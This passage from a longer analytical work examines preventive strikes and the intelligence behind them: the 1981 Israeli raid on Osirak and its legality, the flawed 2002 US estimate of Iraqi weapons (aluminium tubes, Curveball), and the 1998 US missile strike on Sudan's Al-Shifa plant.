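Some senior Israelis had doubts too. Yehoshua Sagi, the head of military intelligence, and Yitzhak Hofi, the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, pressed Begin to call off the strike. In May, François Mitterrand, who was friendlier to Israel than his predecessors and keener on controlling nuclear exports, became president of France. His foreign minister said that month that France would honour its existing agreements, which is unlikely to have reassured Begin. But by the end of the year France had decided that any rebuilt reactor would have to run on Caramel fuel. Reiter finds no solid evidence that the raid caused this decision. If Mitterrand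 would have made it anyway, diplomacy would have achieved part of what Israel wanted within months of the strike.

### The Council's verdict

On 19 June 1981 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 487 (1981)*, which "strongly condemns" the raid as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and calls on Israel not to repeat it or threaten to. The resolution also recognises Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme and considers Iraq entitled to "appropriate redress". It asks Israel, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to put its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards urgently.

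The Council also called the raid a serious threat to the entire safeguards system. The IAEA had inspected Iraq and found no violation, but Israel, which was outside the treaty, bombed the reactor anyway. Eklund concluded that the raid was also an attack on the safeguards system. His worry was reasonable, because a state has less reason to accept inspections if a clean record does not protect it.

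The resolution imposed no sanctions. Iraq's foreign minister blamed the American veto, and Blum said Israel would treat the text "with the respect it deserves".

The United States voted to condemn the raid, but gave more than one reason for thinking it illegal. Jeane Kirkpatrick, its ambassador, told the Council that the United States based its judgement on Israel's failure to exhaust peaceful means. On that reasoning, a state that had tried everything else might be allowed to bomb a reactor. In a much stricter statement from the same year, quoted by Just Security, the United States said there was no evidence that Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and that military capacity alone, however destructive, was not "a sufficient basis" for using force in self-defence. This second reason would rule out most preventive strikes, even after extensive diplomacy, and governments have been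 able to cite whichever of the two suits them.

### The legal defence

Israel said it had acted in self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Yehuda Blum, its ambassador to the UN, dismissed the *Caroline* test as absurd for a state facing nuclear destruction. He argued that the right of self-defence had broadened as weapons became more powerful, and that a small country could not wait for a first strike it might not survive.

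Blum's chief authority for this was Sir Humphrey Waldock, the president of the International Court of Justice, who had written that it would be a "travesty" to make a state wait for a possibly fatal first blow. Iraq's delegate then read out the whole passage. It concerned cases in which the United Nations had failed to act and an attack was "manifestly imminent". In a sentence that Blum left out, Waldock had tied the right of self-defence to "the strict doctrine of the *Caroline*", the test that Israel was asking the Council to abandon.

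Other lawyers offered better arguments. The Christian Science Monitor's *A legal defense of the Israeli raid* noted that Iraq had considered itself at war with Israel since 1948 and had never signed an armistice. A state at war may bomb its enemy's power stations, so on this view Israel did not need to prove that the reactor was making bombs. The argument avoids the problem of imminence, but it allows far too much, because Israel could have bombed any useful Iraqi factory in any year since 1948, and Iraq could have done the same to Israel.

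Shoham points out in *The Israeli Aerial Raid Upon the Iraqi Nuclear Reactor* that international bodies take time to decide and may never decide at all, so a rule that requires their permission could be disastrous for the state under threat. McCormack's *Self-Defense in International Law* (1996) studies how the Charter's drafters and later governments understood anticipatory self-defence and finds the raid legitimate in its particular circumstances. D'Amato, in *Israel's Air Strike Upon the Iraqi Nuclear Reactor* (1983), also considers the raid legal but holds that Israel owed Iraq compensation for the damage. This position has some appeal, because a government that had to pay for what it destroyed might check its evidence more carefully.

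These remain minority views. Israel later treated the raid as a precedent and claimed a right to stop any regional adversary from acquiring nuclear weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* calls this policy the Begin Doctrine. Ireland's delegate to the UN Security Council had already called Israel's claim to such a future right "deeply worrying".

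### What the raid set off

Reiter's article is the best-known argument against the idea that the raid succeeded. The technical evidence supports his first two reasons, that Osirak was badly suited to making plutonium and that France would probably have found out and cut off the fuel if Iraq had tried it anyway. His third reason is that the bombing may have made Saddam want a weapon more.

In September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned in 1979 on suspicion of working with the opposition. According to Jafar's memoir, Saddam said Iraq could not hold off Israeli aggression in future "without something to deter them with". Jafar eventually ran the programme. Former participants say it grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

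After the bombing, Iraq hid its nuclear programme. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that inspectors would keep confirming that the reactor was a ruin while the real work went on elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis to scatter and disguise their buildings and to hide the heat they gave off. With no reactor, Iraq turned to enriching uranium, first by several methods at once and later mainly with centrifuges.

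Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) went further than Reiter, using new Iraqi sources that included interviews with scientists from the programme. It found that Iraq's earlier efforts had been "directionless and disorganized" and that the attack "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist", but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Despite this and gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade later.

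Saddam Hussein had wanted a bomb for years, but Israel's raid may have led him to give thousands of people the money and orders to build one. A foreign attack is a good reason for a leader who has been keeping his options open to take that step. If so, Israel helped to create the intent it feared. The huge secret programme that inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War would then be poor evidence that Israel had been right about Saddam all along, because it would not show what he was doing before the raid.

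Accounts of the Iraqi scientists' testimony conflict. Lewis (2005) reports in *Osirak Revisited* that the scientists were unanimous that Osirak was not part of a secret weapons programme. Yet Reiter cites one of them, Khidhir Hamza, as saying that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his staff to defy the treaty and build a bomb. Several people who knew Hamza's work have accused him of exaggerating, while other scientists had reasons to play down what they had done for Saddam. The war with Iran, which began nine months before the raid, could also have pushed Saddam towards a weapon even if Israel had not bombed the reactor. The testimony gives fairly good support for the claim that the programme became much larger and better organised soon after the bombing.

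The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) describes a classified assessment from the time, in which analysts at the US State Department's intelligence branch concluded that the raid had set Iraq back temporarily but might have done more harm than good. They predicted that Iraq would try to evade inspectors for years.

### Did it buy the decade that mattered?

Kenneth Pollack, a former National Security Council official, defends the raid by arguing that it delayed Saddam just long enough to keep him from having a bomb during the war with Iran or in 1991, after which sanctions and inspections stopped him for good. Jeremy Tamsett, whom Reiter considers the raid's ablest defender, adds that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch to enrichment, which it never mastered. Braut-Hegghammer's finding about the slower route supports this argument.

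The raid kept Iraq from getting a bomb only if Iraq would otherwise have used Osirak to build one by about 1990. Saddam would have had to commit to building a weapon without the provocation of an attack. His engineers would have had to irradiate uranium for years while French technicians watched, or seize the reactor's fuel and build a weapon before anyone could stop them. Tamsett understates the difficulty by assuming that the reactor could produce 25 kg of plutonium a year, far above every other estimate.

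The Iraqis would also have had to design the bomb. In 1991, after a decade of lavish spending, they still had not fully worked out the explosive lenses, the neutron initiator that starts the chain reaction, or how to make a device small enough to deliver. Reiter thinks these design problems alone would have kept Iraq from having a weapon by the Gulf War, with or without the raid. A defender of the raid could argue that Iraq might have moved people from enrichment to design once it had plutonium, but before the raid it had far fewer people to move.

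The sceptics also make assumptions. Reiter assumes that France would have kept watching the reactor throughout the 1980s and been willing to cut off a paying customer. Braut-Hegghammer's account suggests that the raid made things worse only if Saddam would otherwise have let the programme drift, even while fighting Iran and believing that Israel had nuclear weapons. Reiter also trusts that inspectors would have caught cheating at Osirak, but they missed the secret programme for ten years. This does not refute him, because watching a declared reactor is much easier than finding an undeclared plant, but it is a reason for less confidence.

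Iraq's actions in 1990 partly support each side. After invading Kuwait in August, Saddam started a crash programme to make one bomb from the highly enriched fuel that Iraq held for its reactors, including the 12 kg from France. So he was willing to break safeguards openly once he felt desperate enough, as Israel had warned. But the raid had not destroyed this fuel, and his scientists still could not finish a weapon before the war.

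Iraq would probably not have had a bomb by 1991 even without the raid, and the raid probably led to a more serious programme than Iraq would otherwise have had. Jafar estimated in 1990 that the centrifuges would be ready by 1993 or 1994, and the former weapons inspector David Albright thought Iraq could have had enough uranium for two bombs by 1995. If the raid did gain time, that time proved valuable because Saddam invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed, which Begin could not have planned on in 1981.

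## Iraq, 2002–03: a war on a mistaken estimate

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors uncovered the enrichment programme that Iraq had built in secret since the Osirak raid. American intelligence analysts had missed most of it. In November 1990 they had thought Iraq unlikely to have a bomb before the late 1990s. It had in fact been much closer, and the analysts were determined not to underestimate Iraq again.

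The 1991 ceasefire obliged Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to let inspectors confirm this. Iraq obstructed the inspectors for years, and they left in 1998. After that, the United States had to judge Iraq's programmes mainly from satellite pictures, Iraqi purchases abroad and defectors' accounts. US intelligence agencies concluded from this evidence that Iraq had banned weapons and was working on more, and they told President George W. Bush so. In March 2003 the United States led an invasion to disarm Iraq, but found almost no banned weapons or weapons programmes.

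### The October 2002 estimate

A National Intelligence Estimate is the American intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint judgement, and it normally takes several months to produce. On 9 September 2002 Senator Richard Durbin asked for one on Iraq within three weeks.

In the National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), the agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. They put its chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 tonnes, and thought it had mobile plants for making biological agents. Most of them also judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. These agencies thought it would probably have a bomb between 2007 and 2009, or within a year if it could buy the fissile material abroad.

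The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) gives the fullest account of how US intelligence agencies reached their judgements about Iraq's weapons programmes. Judge Laurence Silberman and former senator Charles Robb led the commission, which President Bush had appointed. Its members included Henry Rowen, who had argued for bombing China's nuclear plants in 1964. The commission reports that the agencies had high confidence in their judgement about Iraq's biological programme and moderate confidence in their judgement about its nuclear programme, and that both judgements were wrong.

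The analysts were much less sure what Saddam Hussein would do with his weapons, and had low confidence in their ability to say when he would use them. They thought he was refraining from terrorist attacks on the United States because he did not want to give Washington a stronger reason for war, but would probably attempt such attacks if he feared that his regime would fall. The agencies' view of his intent was therefore an argument against invading, because an invasion would make him fear this.

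### The aluminium tubes

As late as December 2000 the agencies saw no sign that Iraq had taken major steps to restart its nuclear programme. They began to change their minds in March 2001, when they learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes.

*Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright, 2003) reports that Iraq's military purchasing organisation set out in 2000 to buy 60,000 tubes at about $15 each. It used a trader in Baghdad, who worked through a company in Jordan that found a manufacturer in China. In 2001 the Jordanian government seized the first container, which held about 2,000 tubes. Each was made of 7075-T6, a very strong aluminium alloy, and was 900 mm long and 81 mm across, with walls 3.3 mm thick. Whatever the tubes were for, UN sanctions barred Iraq from importing them without supervision, so buying them through intermediaries did not show that Iraq wanted them for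 a nuclear programme.

A CIA analyst who had once worked on American centrifuges concluded that the tubes were rotors, the fast-spinning cylinders in which a centrifuge enriches uranium. He compared them with two old designs. One, named after the engineer Gernot Zippe, came from Soviet work in the 1940s and 1950s. A Zippe rotor 81 mm across would have been less than 400 mm long, with a wall of about 1 mm or less, so the Iraqis would have had to shorten every tube and remove about 70% of its wall thickness. The other design, by the American Jesse Beams, had thicker walls, but nobody had used it to produce enriched uranium in quantity.

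All the agencies accepted that about 25,000 centrifuges with rotors of this size could make enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs a year. The Department of Energy, which had most of the government's centrifuge experts, doubted that anyone would build such a plant. Before 1991 Iraq had built a prototype centrifuge with four to five times the capacity, and no country seeking a first bomb had ever run so many machines. The plant would also need 25,000 upper bearings, 25,000 lower bearings and 50,000 end caps, and nobody had detected Iraq buying them.

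A simpler explanation was that Iraq wanted the new tubes for rockets. In the 1980s it had bought Italian Medusa rockets, which helicopters fire at ground targets, and copied them to make a rocket for its infantry. It had imported 160,000 tubes for the copies, of the same alloy, length, diameter and wall thickness as the new ones. Inspectors had seen thousands of the older tubes in the 1990s. Many had corroded because the Iraqis stored them outdoors, and by 2000 Iraq was running short of good ones.

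The CIA replied that the new tubes were too good for rockets. It said that the alloy was stronger than a rocket needed, that the dimensions were too exact, and that Iraq was paying too much. These were claims that anyone could check, and they were wrong or weak:

- Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries had made rockets from the same alloy.
- The army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which was supposed to know about conventional weapons, called the tolerances, meaning how precisely each tube had to match its specified dimensions, excessive for a rocket. Its analysts did not know what tolerances the Iraqi rocket, the Italian original or comparable American rockets required. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* gives the explanation offered by engineers outside the CIA, that unskilled engineers copying a foreign design would try to match it as exactly as they could.
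- The estimate treated a price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign of high priority. The Department of Energy asked an American manufacturer for a quotation and got $19.27, without the tight tolerances.

In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested finding the Medusa's specifications to settle what the tubes were for. The agency refused because it had already decided they were for centrifuges.

Much of the trouble came from asking whether the tubes could be used in centrifuges, which no one disputed. But a country that made 81 mm rockets would order 81 mm tubes whether or not it also wanted a bomb, so the order was weak evidence of a nuclear purpose.

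The Department of Energy disputed that the tubes were for nuclear use but agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It based this on Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and machine tools, the reassembly of its nuclear scientists, and reports that it was looking for uranium in Africa. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the whole nuclear judgement. It believed that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to get the means to build them, but it found the evidence inadequate to show a coherent programme. It also thought the Iraqis had been too careless about secrecy for the tubes to be meant for nuclear use.

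The phrase "most agencies" therefore obscured a serious disagreement over the evidence. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency told the commission that without the tubes they would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, while the Department of Energy reached the same conclusion only by leaving the tubes out. Refuting either set of reasons would have broken the majority's case, but readers told only how many agencies agreed would not have known that.

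### How the dissents faded

On 8 September 2002, before the agencies had met to settle the estimate, the *New York Times* published a leak about the tubes. The same day Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said on television that they were "really only suited", or words very close to that, to nuclear weapons programmes. The newspaper's later investigation, *Alluminium tubes*, found that her staff had heard almost a year earlier that the government's best nuclear experts seriously doubted this. On 12 September Bush told the UN General Assembly that Iraq had tried to buy tubes "used to enrich uranium for a nuclear weapon".

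In October the CIA published *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), a public version of the estimate. The secret text began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, while the public paper began "Iraq has continued". Officials had started the public paper months before the estimate, and they dropped phrases such as "we assess" when they brought the two into line. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* underlines everything that the public version left out. The National Security Archive (2004) notes that most of what the CIA has released of the secret estimate first came out in July 2003, four months after the invasion.

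The British government conceded in its dossier of September 2002 that there was no definitive intelligence linking the tubes to a nuclear programme. Tony Blair, the prime minister, left out this caveat when he mentioned the tubes to Parliament on the day the dossier was published.

Colin Powell, the secretary of state, told the Security Council on 5 February 2003 that most American experts thought the tubes were for centrifuges. Albright argues that this was true only if one counted agencies, since nearly all the centrifuge specialists who had looked at the question disagreed. Powell mentioned a dissent but attributed it to "other experts, and the Iraqis themselves". Houston Wood, a centrifuge expert who had rejected the CIA's theory in 2001, called this "a slap in the face".

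### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

The evidence for the biological judgement was narrower. Nearly all of it came from an Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who had sought asylum abroad. Between January 2000 and September 2001 he supplied almost 100 reports about trucks fitted out to make biological agents. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and would not let the Americans do so. The Defense Intelligence Agency passed on his reports without vetting him, because it considered that the analysts' job.

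There were early reasons to doubt Curveball. An American who met him in May 2000 noticed that he had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the foreign intelligence service handling him had said he spoke none. Satellite pictures showed a wall across the route he said the trucks took, but analysts guessed that it was a temporary wall the Iraqis had put up as a deception. In the autumn of 2002 an officer of the foreign service told a senior CIA official over lunch that Curveball might be making things up. That December a CIA officer argued at a heated meeting that nobody should rely on him. The analysts who defended him won the argument, and nobody told Powell about the doubts before his speech.

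The agencies cited three other sources, who had each provided one report. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, so analysts went on using it. Curveball's stories then affected the chemical judgement. One senior analyst said he and his colleagues had been coming to think Iraq had little of a chemical programme, until they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

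After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball had lost his government job in 1995 and had been outside Iraq at the time of the biological agent accident he claimed to have witnessed. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004.

### What inspectors found, before and after

Inspectors returned to Iraq at the end of 2002. They obtained design documents, purchase records and minutes of the committee in charge of the rocket, some of them on surprise visits. On 27 January 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that the tubes appeared to be for rockets and were not directly suitable for centrifuges. On 7 March he reported that the agency had found no evidence or plausible sign of a revived nuclear programme.

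ElBaradei's inspectors also examined documents that purported to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger, and saw at once that they were forgeries. One referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. The United States had held copies since October, but the CIA had not examined them before Bush mentioned African uranium in his State of the Union address in January.

Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, was more guarded because Iraq still could not account for everything it had once made. But on 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion, he too reported no evidence of mobile biological plants, and he thought the remaining disarmament tasks would take months rather than years.

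The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that then searched the country, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and that its ability to restart had decayed since. Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. The team found no substantial chemical stockpile and no credible sign of new production. The trailers that American troops had taken for mobile laboratories were almost certainly for making hydrogen. The agencies had been right that some of Iraq's missiles exceeded the permitted range of 150 km.

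The investigators thought rockets were the best explanation for the tubes, although a few facts did not fit easily. Iraq had accepted lower-quality tubes from its own factories while still trying to buy better ones abroad. The investigators attributed this to engineers who feared their boss and tightened the specifications to look effective. They also found that Iraq already owned 500 tonnes of aluminium shafts 120 mm across, a better size for centrifuges, and was using them up in rocket production.

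The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions had ended, and that his first priority was to end the sanctions. He had no written plan, so the investigators relied largely on what his subordinates understood him to want. They also offered a reason why he behaved as if he had weapons when he had none. He needed to satisfy the inspectors to end the sanctions, but he also needed to look strong to his neighbours and his own people.

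Defenders of the war have emphasised this finding. Iraq was evading sanctions, and American analysts estimated that its income from illicit oil sales and similar trade had risen from $580 million in 1998 to about $3 billion in 2002. If sanctions had collapsed, Saddam might well have restarted his weapons programme. But the finding is a better argument for keeping inspectors in Iraq than for invading it, because he was waiting for sanctions to end, which other governments could still prevent, and Iraq was further from a bomb in 2003 than it had been in 1991.

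### Why the analysts were wrong

The Senate Intelligence Committee published the first major American inquiry in July 2004. Kerr's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004) reports that the committee found the estimate's main judgements either overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence. The committee blamed "groupthink", according to the Los Angeles Times' *What other inquiries found* (2005).

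Lord Butler's review for the British government came out the same month. It found that ministers and officials had relied on the intelligence more than its quality justified, and that the public dossier had not made its limits clear enough. It also found a tendency to overreact to earlier errors, so that worst-case estimates lost their caveats and became the accepted view. Butler thought the British claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa was well founded, because it rested on intelligence other than the forged papers. The Iraq Survey Group, however, found no evidence of such a search after 1991.

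The WMD Commission gives the most detailed explanation. Its members blamed the analysts for letting their suspicion of Saddam harden until no evidence could count against it. They did not blame them for the suspicion itself, since Saddam had used chemical weapons, hidden programmes and lied to inspectors. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story and further proof of a nuclear purpose. When years of searching turned up no mobile laboratories, the CIA told a senior official that this showed "they are well hidden".

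In effect, the analysts required proof that Iraq had no weapons. American policy did put that burden on Iraq, which the Security Council had ordered to account for its arsenal. This was a defensible rule for diplomats, but it gave analysts no evidence of what weapons Iraq had.

Caveats disappeared at several stages. Analysts built new judgements on old ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. They estimated that Iraq had up to 500 tonnes of chemical agents, largely from gaps in its accounts and its capacity to produce more. They then concluded that Iraq had added much of this in the past year, because satellite images showed busy traffic at ammunition depots. But satellites had been photographing suspected weapons sites more than twice as often as before, and the analysts, who did not know this, mistook some of the extra images for extra activity. The president's daily intelligence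 briefing made the judgements seem more certain, because its headlines omitted caveats and several articles based on one source looked like independent confirmation.

Several analysts said afterwards that they could not see how they might have reached a different conclusion, and the commission partly agreed. It thought an estimate based openly on Saddam's past conduct would still have been wrong, but "far more defensible". A good estimate in 2002 would probably have said that Iraq might well have chemical and biological weapons, that nobody had solid evidence of them, and that the tubes were probably for rockets. The case for war would then have been much weaker, particularly on the nuclear question.

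The CIA's first remedy was to add "devil's advocate" reviews to future estimates, the Toledo Blade (2004) reported. Formal dissent can help, but in 2002 the centrifuge experts had dissented in writing, and agencies that knew little about centrifuges outvoted them. The failure later made American analysts more cautious about Syria and Iran.

### Was there political pressure?

The commission interviewed the analysts who had worked on Iraqi weapons, and all of them denied that political pressure had changed their judgements. The CIA's ombudsman also concluded that it had not. The main errors predated the rush to war, since Curveball's reports began in early 2000, under President Clinton, and the tubes theory dates from the spring of 2001.

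Pressure can exist without an order, though. One senior intelligence officer described a "zeitgeist" in which everyone assumed war was coming. A Department of Energy analyst denied any pressure but admitted that his department had not wanted to announce, before a war, that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. Two CIA analysts who pressed for corrections after the invasion said they had to leave their unit. Albright also notes that the agencies apparently voted on the tubes after senior officials had already given their own answer on television.

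The commission had no authority to investigate how politicians used the intelligence, but the Senate committee eventually did so. Its chairman, the Democrat Jay Rockefeller, said that the administration had repeatedly presented intelligence as fact when it was "unsubstantiated, contradicted, or even non-existent", in a statement quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*. The public claims about the tubes support him. There is strong evidence that officials concealed how much the analysts disagreed, but only weak evidence that they forced analysts to change their conclusions. This could happen without anyone lying about whether Iraq had weapons, because most of the people involved believed it did.

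### A wider imminence, and a narrower legal claim

The Bush administration published a new National Security Strategy in September 2002, while the agencies were working on the estimate. The strategy accepted that lawyers had usually tied pre-emption to an imminent threat, typically armies visibly preparing to attack, but argued that terrorists and hostile states with weapons of mass destruction would give no such warning. Governments must therefore "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to their enemies' capabilities and objectives, it said. It also held that the greater the threat, the stronger the case for acting first, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack".

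The strategy called its approach pre-emption, but most of what it described was preventive action. The case for acting early has some merit against a terrorist group that already has a weapon, when only the time and place of the attack may be unknown. With Iraq, it was uncertain whether the weapons existed. A rule that lets a government act sooner when the danger is greater gives a lot of power to whoever estimates the danger.

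Before the Security Council, the governments that invaded Iraq relied mainly on a different argument, that existing resolutions already authorised force. In 1990 the Council had authorised force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and restore peace in the region. In 1991 it made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. In November 2002, in Resolution 1441, it found Iraq in material breach and offered it a final opportunity to comply. The United States and Britain argued that Iraq's continued failure to comply revived the 1990 authorisation. Their opponents replied that only the Council could decide this, and that Resolution 1441 provided for it to meet again and consider the matter. The United States and Britain had sought a further resolution but abandoned it when they could not get the votes.

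The confidential advice that Lord Goldsmith, the British attorney general, gave on 7 March 2003 shows why Britain preferred this argument. He thought a reasonable case could be made that the old authority to use force had revived, though a new resolution would be safer. He did not think international law recognised a broad right to pre-empt future dangers. The argument from the resolutions also required less evidence, because Iraq could be in breach for failing to account for its old weapons even if it no longer had any.

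The UN panel of 2004 wrote with this war in mind. It held that decisions on preventive force belong to the Security Council, and it saw no need to rewrite or reinterpret Article 51. Iraq is a fairly good case for the panel's view. Most Council members wanted to give the inspectors more time, and the inspectors were already getting the nuclear question right. The Council did not have better intelligence than Washington, however, since other major services also thought that Iraq had banned weapons. In 2005 the UN's members declared the Charter sufficient for dealing with every kind of threat, and did not adopt the panel's tests for the use of force.

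### Should anyone have a licence?

In *Preventive War* (2004), the philosopher David Luban asks what would happen if every state followed a rule that allowed preventive war. Rivals everywhere arm against each other, and each could usually find grounds to fear what the other might do in ten years. Each would also have a reason to strike sooner, because it would know that the other was entitled to strike first. Luban concludes that such a rule would make war far too common, even if some of the wars it allowed were justified.

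Luban accepts an exception for a state threatened by a "rogue state", which he identifies by its militarism, an ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on that ideology and a growing capacity to do serious harm. This exception is much narrower than the American strategy, and some of its criteria are easy to observe. But Saddam's Iraq had a long record of violence, and the estimate was wrong about whether its capacity was growing. A government that sincerely believed the estimate could have thought that Iraq met Luban's test.

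Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), think that preventive force can sometimes be justified to protect people from massive violations of their basic rights, but they would hold states accountable for the evidence behind it. A government would have to present its evidence to the Security Council before acting and accept an impartial inquiry afterwards. If the inquiry found that the threat had not been real, the attackers would face penalties, such as paying more of the cost of rebuilding. If it found that they had been right, the states that had opposed them would have to contribute. A government that failed to win over the Council could take its case to a coalition of democracies on similar terms.

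Powerful states have little reason to agree to this, and some evidence is hard to share. The CIA could not question Curveball until 2004, so no outside panel would have met him in 2002. Penalties may also fail to deter a government that is sure of its case, because it expects the inquiry to vindicate it.

Still, the first outsiders to examine the Niger papers found that they were not authentic. The prospect of being held responsible for a mistake might also have led someone in Washington to ask more questions about the tubes. One of the most useful checks, comparing the tubes with the specifications of an Italian rocket, would have taken almost no effort.

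## Sudan 1998 and Syria 2007: judging a building's purpose

A government considering bombing a building has to work out what the building is and what its owners intend to do with it. A single building should be easier to assess than an entire country's weapons programmes, which American analysts misjudged in 2002, because someone can photograph it or collect soil from outside the fence. Even so, on 20 August 1998 the United States destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan without being sure what it made. On 6 September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in Syria that American analysts were certain was a nuclear reactor, although they had found no weapons programme for it to serve.

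### A soil sample from Khartoum

On 7 August 1998 Osama bin Laden's terrorist network, al-Qaeda, bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania and killed hundreds of people. The United States retaliated with cruise missiles. It aimed most of them at camps in Afghanistan, where it hoped to kill bin Laden, and the rest at Al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum, Sudan.

President Bill Clinton told Congress in a letter that the United States had faced an "imminent threat" and that the strikes were necessary and proportionate (quoted in *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States*, D.C. Circuit, 2010). This was a stronger claim of self-defence against al-Qaeda than Israel had made in 1981, because al-Qaeda had just attacked. Since Sudan had not attacked the United States, the claim of self-defence for the Khartoum strike depended on whether the plant was helping bin Laden.

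The evidence against the plant in Sudan began with a soil sample taken nearby, which the CIA reported had tested positive for EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. Accounts differ on when and where the sample was taken. A History News Network article defending the strike says the CIA collected it in the spring of 1998, 60 feet outside the main gate, while others place the spot across the road. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999), a chemistry magazine article, reports that the CIA supposedly took the sample two months before the attack and analysed it a month later. The government never published the laboratory results. An internal CIA memo written about a month before the strike recommended collecting more samples before reaching any conclusion, but the case for the attack still relied on this one.

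Officials told reporters that they found the sample persuasive because they knew of no use for EMPTA except making nerve agent (CBS News, *Sudan Plant*). Iraq had also admitted to UN inspectors that it had planned to make VX from EMPTA. According to Clarke and McCarthy (2000), in *Response to the President Concerning the Al-Shifa Target*, it was the only country the Americans knew of that had pursued this method. Richard Clarke was Clinton's counterterrorism coordinator, and Mary McCarthy handled intelligence on the National Security Council staff. They wrote the paper after Clinton asked whether the CIA had picked the wrong target in Sudan, as it had when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

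If the finding was right, it was the kind of evidence analysts rarely get. A plant that makes medicines has tanks, pipes and chemists whether or not it also makes weapons, but it has little reason to have EMPTA.

### Other explanations for the EMPTA

Some chemists doubted that EMPTA was useful only for weapons. R.J.P. Williams, a professor of inorganic chemistry at Oxford, told The Nation that it could also be an intermediate in making agricultural pesticides, and that traces in nearby soil proved nothing unless the government disclosed where it had found them and in what quantity. The laboratory may also have mistaken a related compound for EMPTA. This idea, credited to a former US Army chemical weapons specialist, was already circulating in an online discussion that Bizzigotti (1998) joined with *Oooops?* less than two weeks after the strike.

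Even if the sample was genuine, the building may have been the wrong one. The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported that UN inspectors had suspected for months that Iraq had moved some of its chemical weapons work to Sudan, but that they were interested in a smaller, more heavily guarded site elsewhere in Khartoum. Jamal al-Fadl, a defector from al-Qaeda, later testified at the embassy bombers' trial about chemical weapons work in the city, but at a site called Hilat Koko, not Al-Shifa (New York Review of Books). His testimony makes the American fear of a nerve agent programme in Khartoum more credible, but it weakens the case for choosing Al-Shifa as the target.

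In September 1998 the plant's owner, Salah Idris, commissioned his own study. Thomas Tullius, the head of Boston University's chemistry department, oversaw it. According to WSWS (1999), a socialist news site, the samples came from 13 places, including the septic tank, where chemicals from the whole plant collected. European laboratories tested samples for EMPTA, its breakdown product EMPA, and 25 pesticides, and found no EMPTA or EMPA in any of them.

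One of the laboratories also added EMPTA to Sudanese soil to see how long it would last. After five days, the laboratory could recover less than 2%. If the breakdown continued at that rate, almost none would have survived the month that reportedly passed before the CIA's sample was tested, unless the agency had preserved the sample. EMPA should last much longer, probably for years. Rouhi points to a Kurdish village in Iraq where British scientists found a very similar compound, left by the nerve agent sarin, four years after a chemical attack.

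Idris paid for this work, and his samples came from the ruins of the plant. They are still fairly good evidence that the plant did not produce EMPTA in quantity, since some of the waste should have reached the septic tank, but they are weaker evidence that nobody ever stored a drum of it there or spilled some on the road.

Even without Idris's study, a single sample was limited evidence. Suppose that one sample in twenty would test positive outside a plant that had never made EMPTA, because of contamination, a mix-up or a laboratory error. A positive result would then multiply the odds that the plant had made it by at most twenty. An analyst who had started with a 2% chance would raise it to at most about 29%, and one who had started with 20% would raise it to at most about 83%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the CIA memo's advice was good. A second sample, taken on a different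 day and tested in a different laboratory, would have removed much of the doubt about error.

### The connection to bin Laden

The government also needed to connect the plant to bin Laden. Before the strike, American intelligence agencies judged that Al-Shifa belonged to Sudan's Military Industries Corporation, which ran the country's chemical weapons work and had received money from bin Laden. According to Clarke and McCarthy's paper, the agencies inferred this from the soil sample, the corporation's role in chemical weapons, and bin Laden's ties to the corporation.

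The soil was therefore the evidence that the plant made a nerve agent ingredient, and much of the evidence that the plant belonged to an organisation bin Laden had paid. If the test was wrong, both conclusions were doubtful. Officials who heard about a chemical finding, a military connection and a terrorist connection could easily have thought they had three separate reasons to worry.

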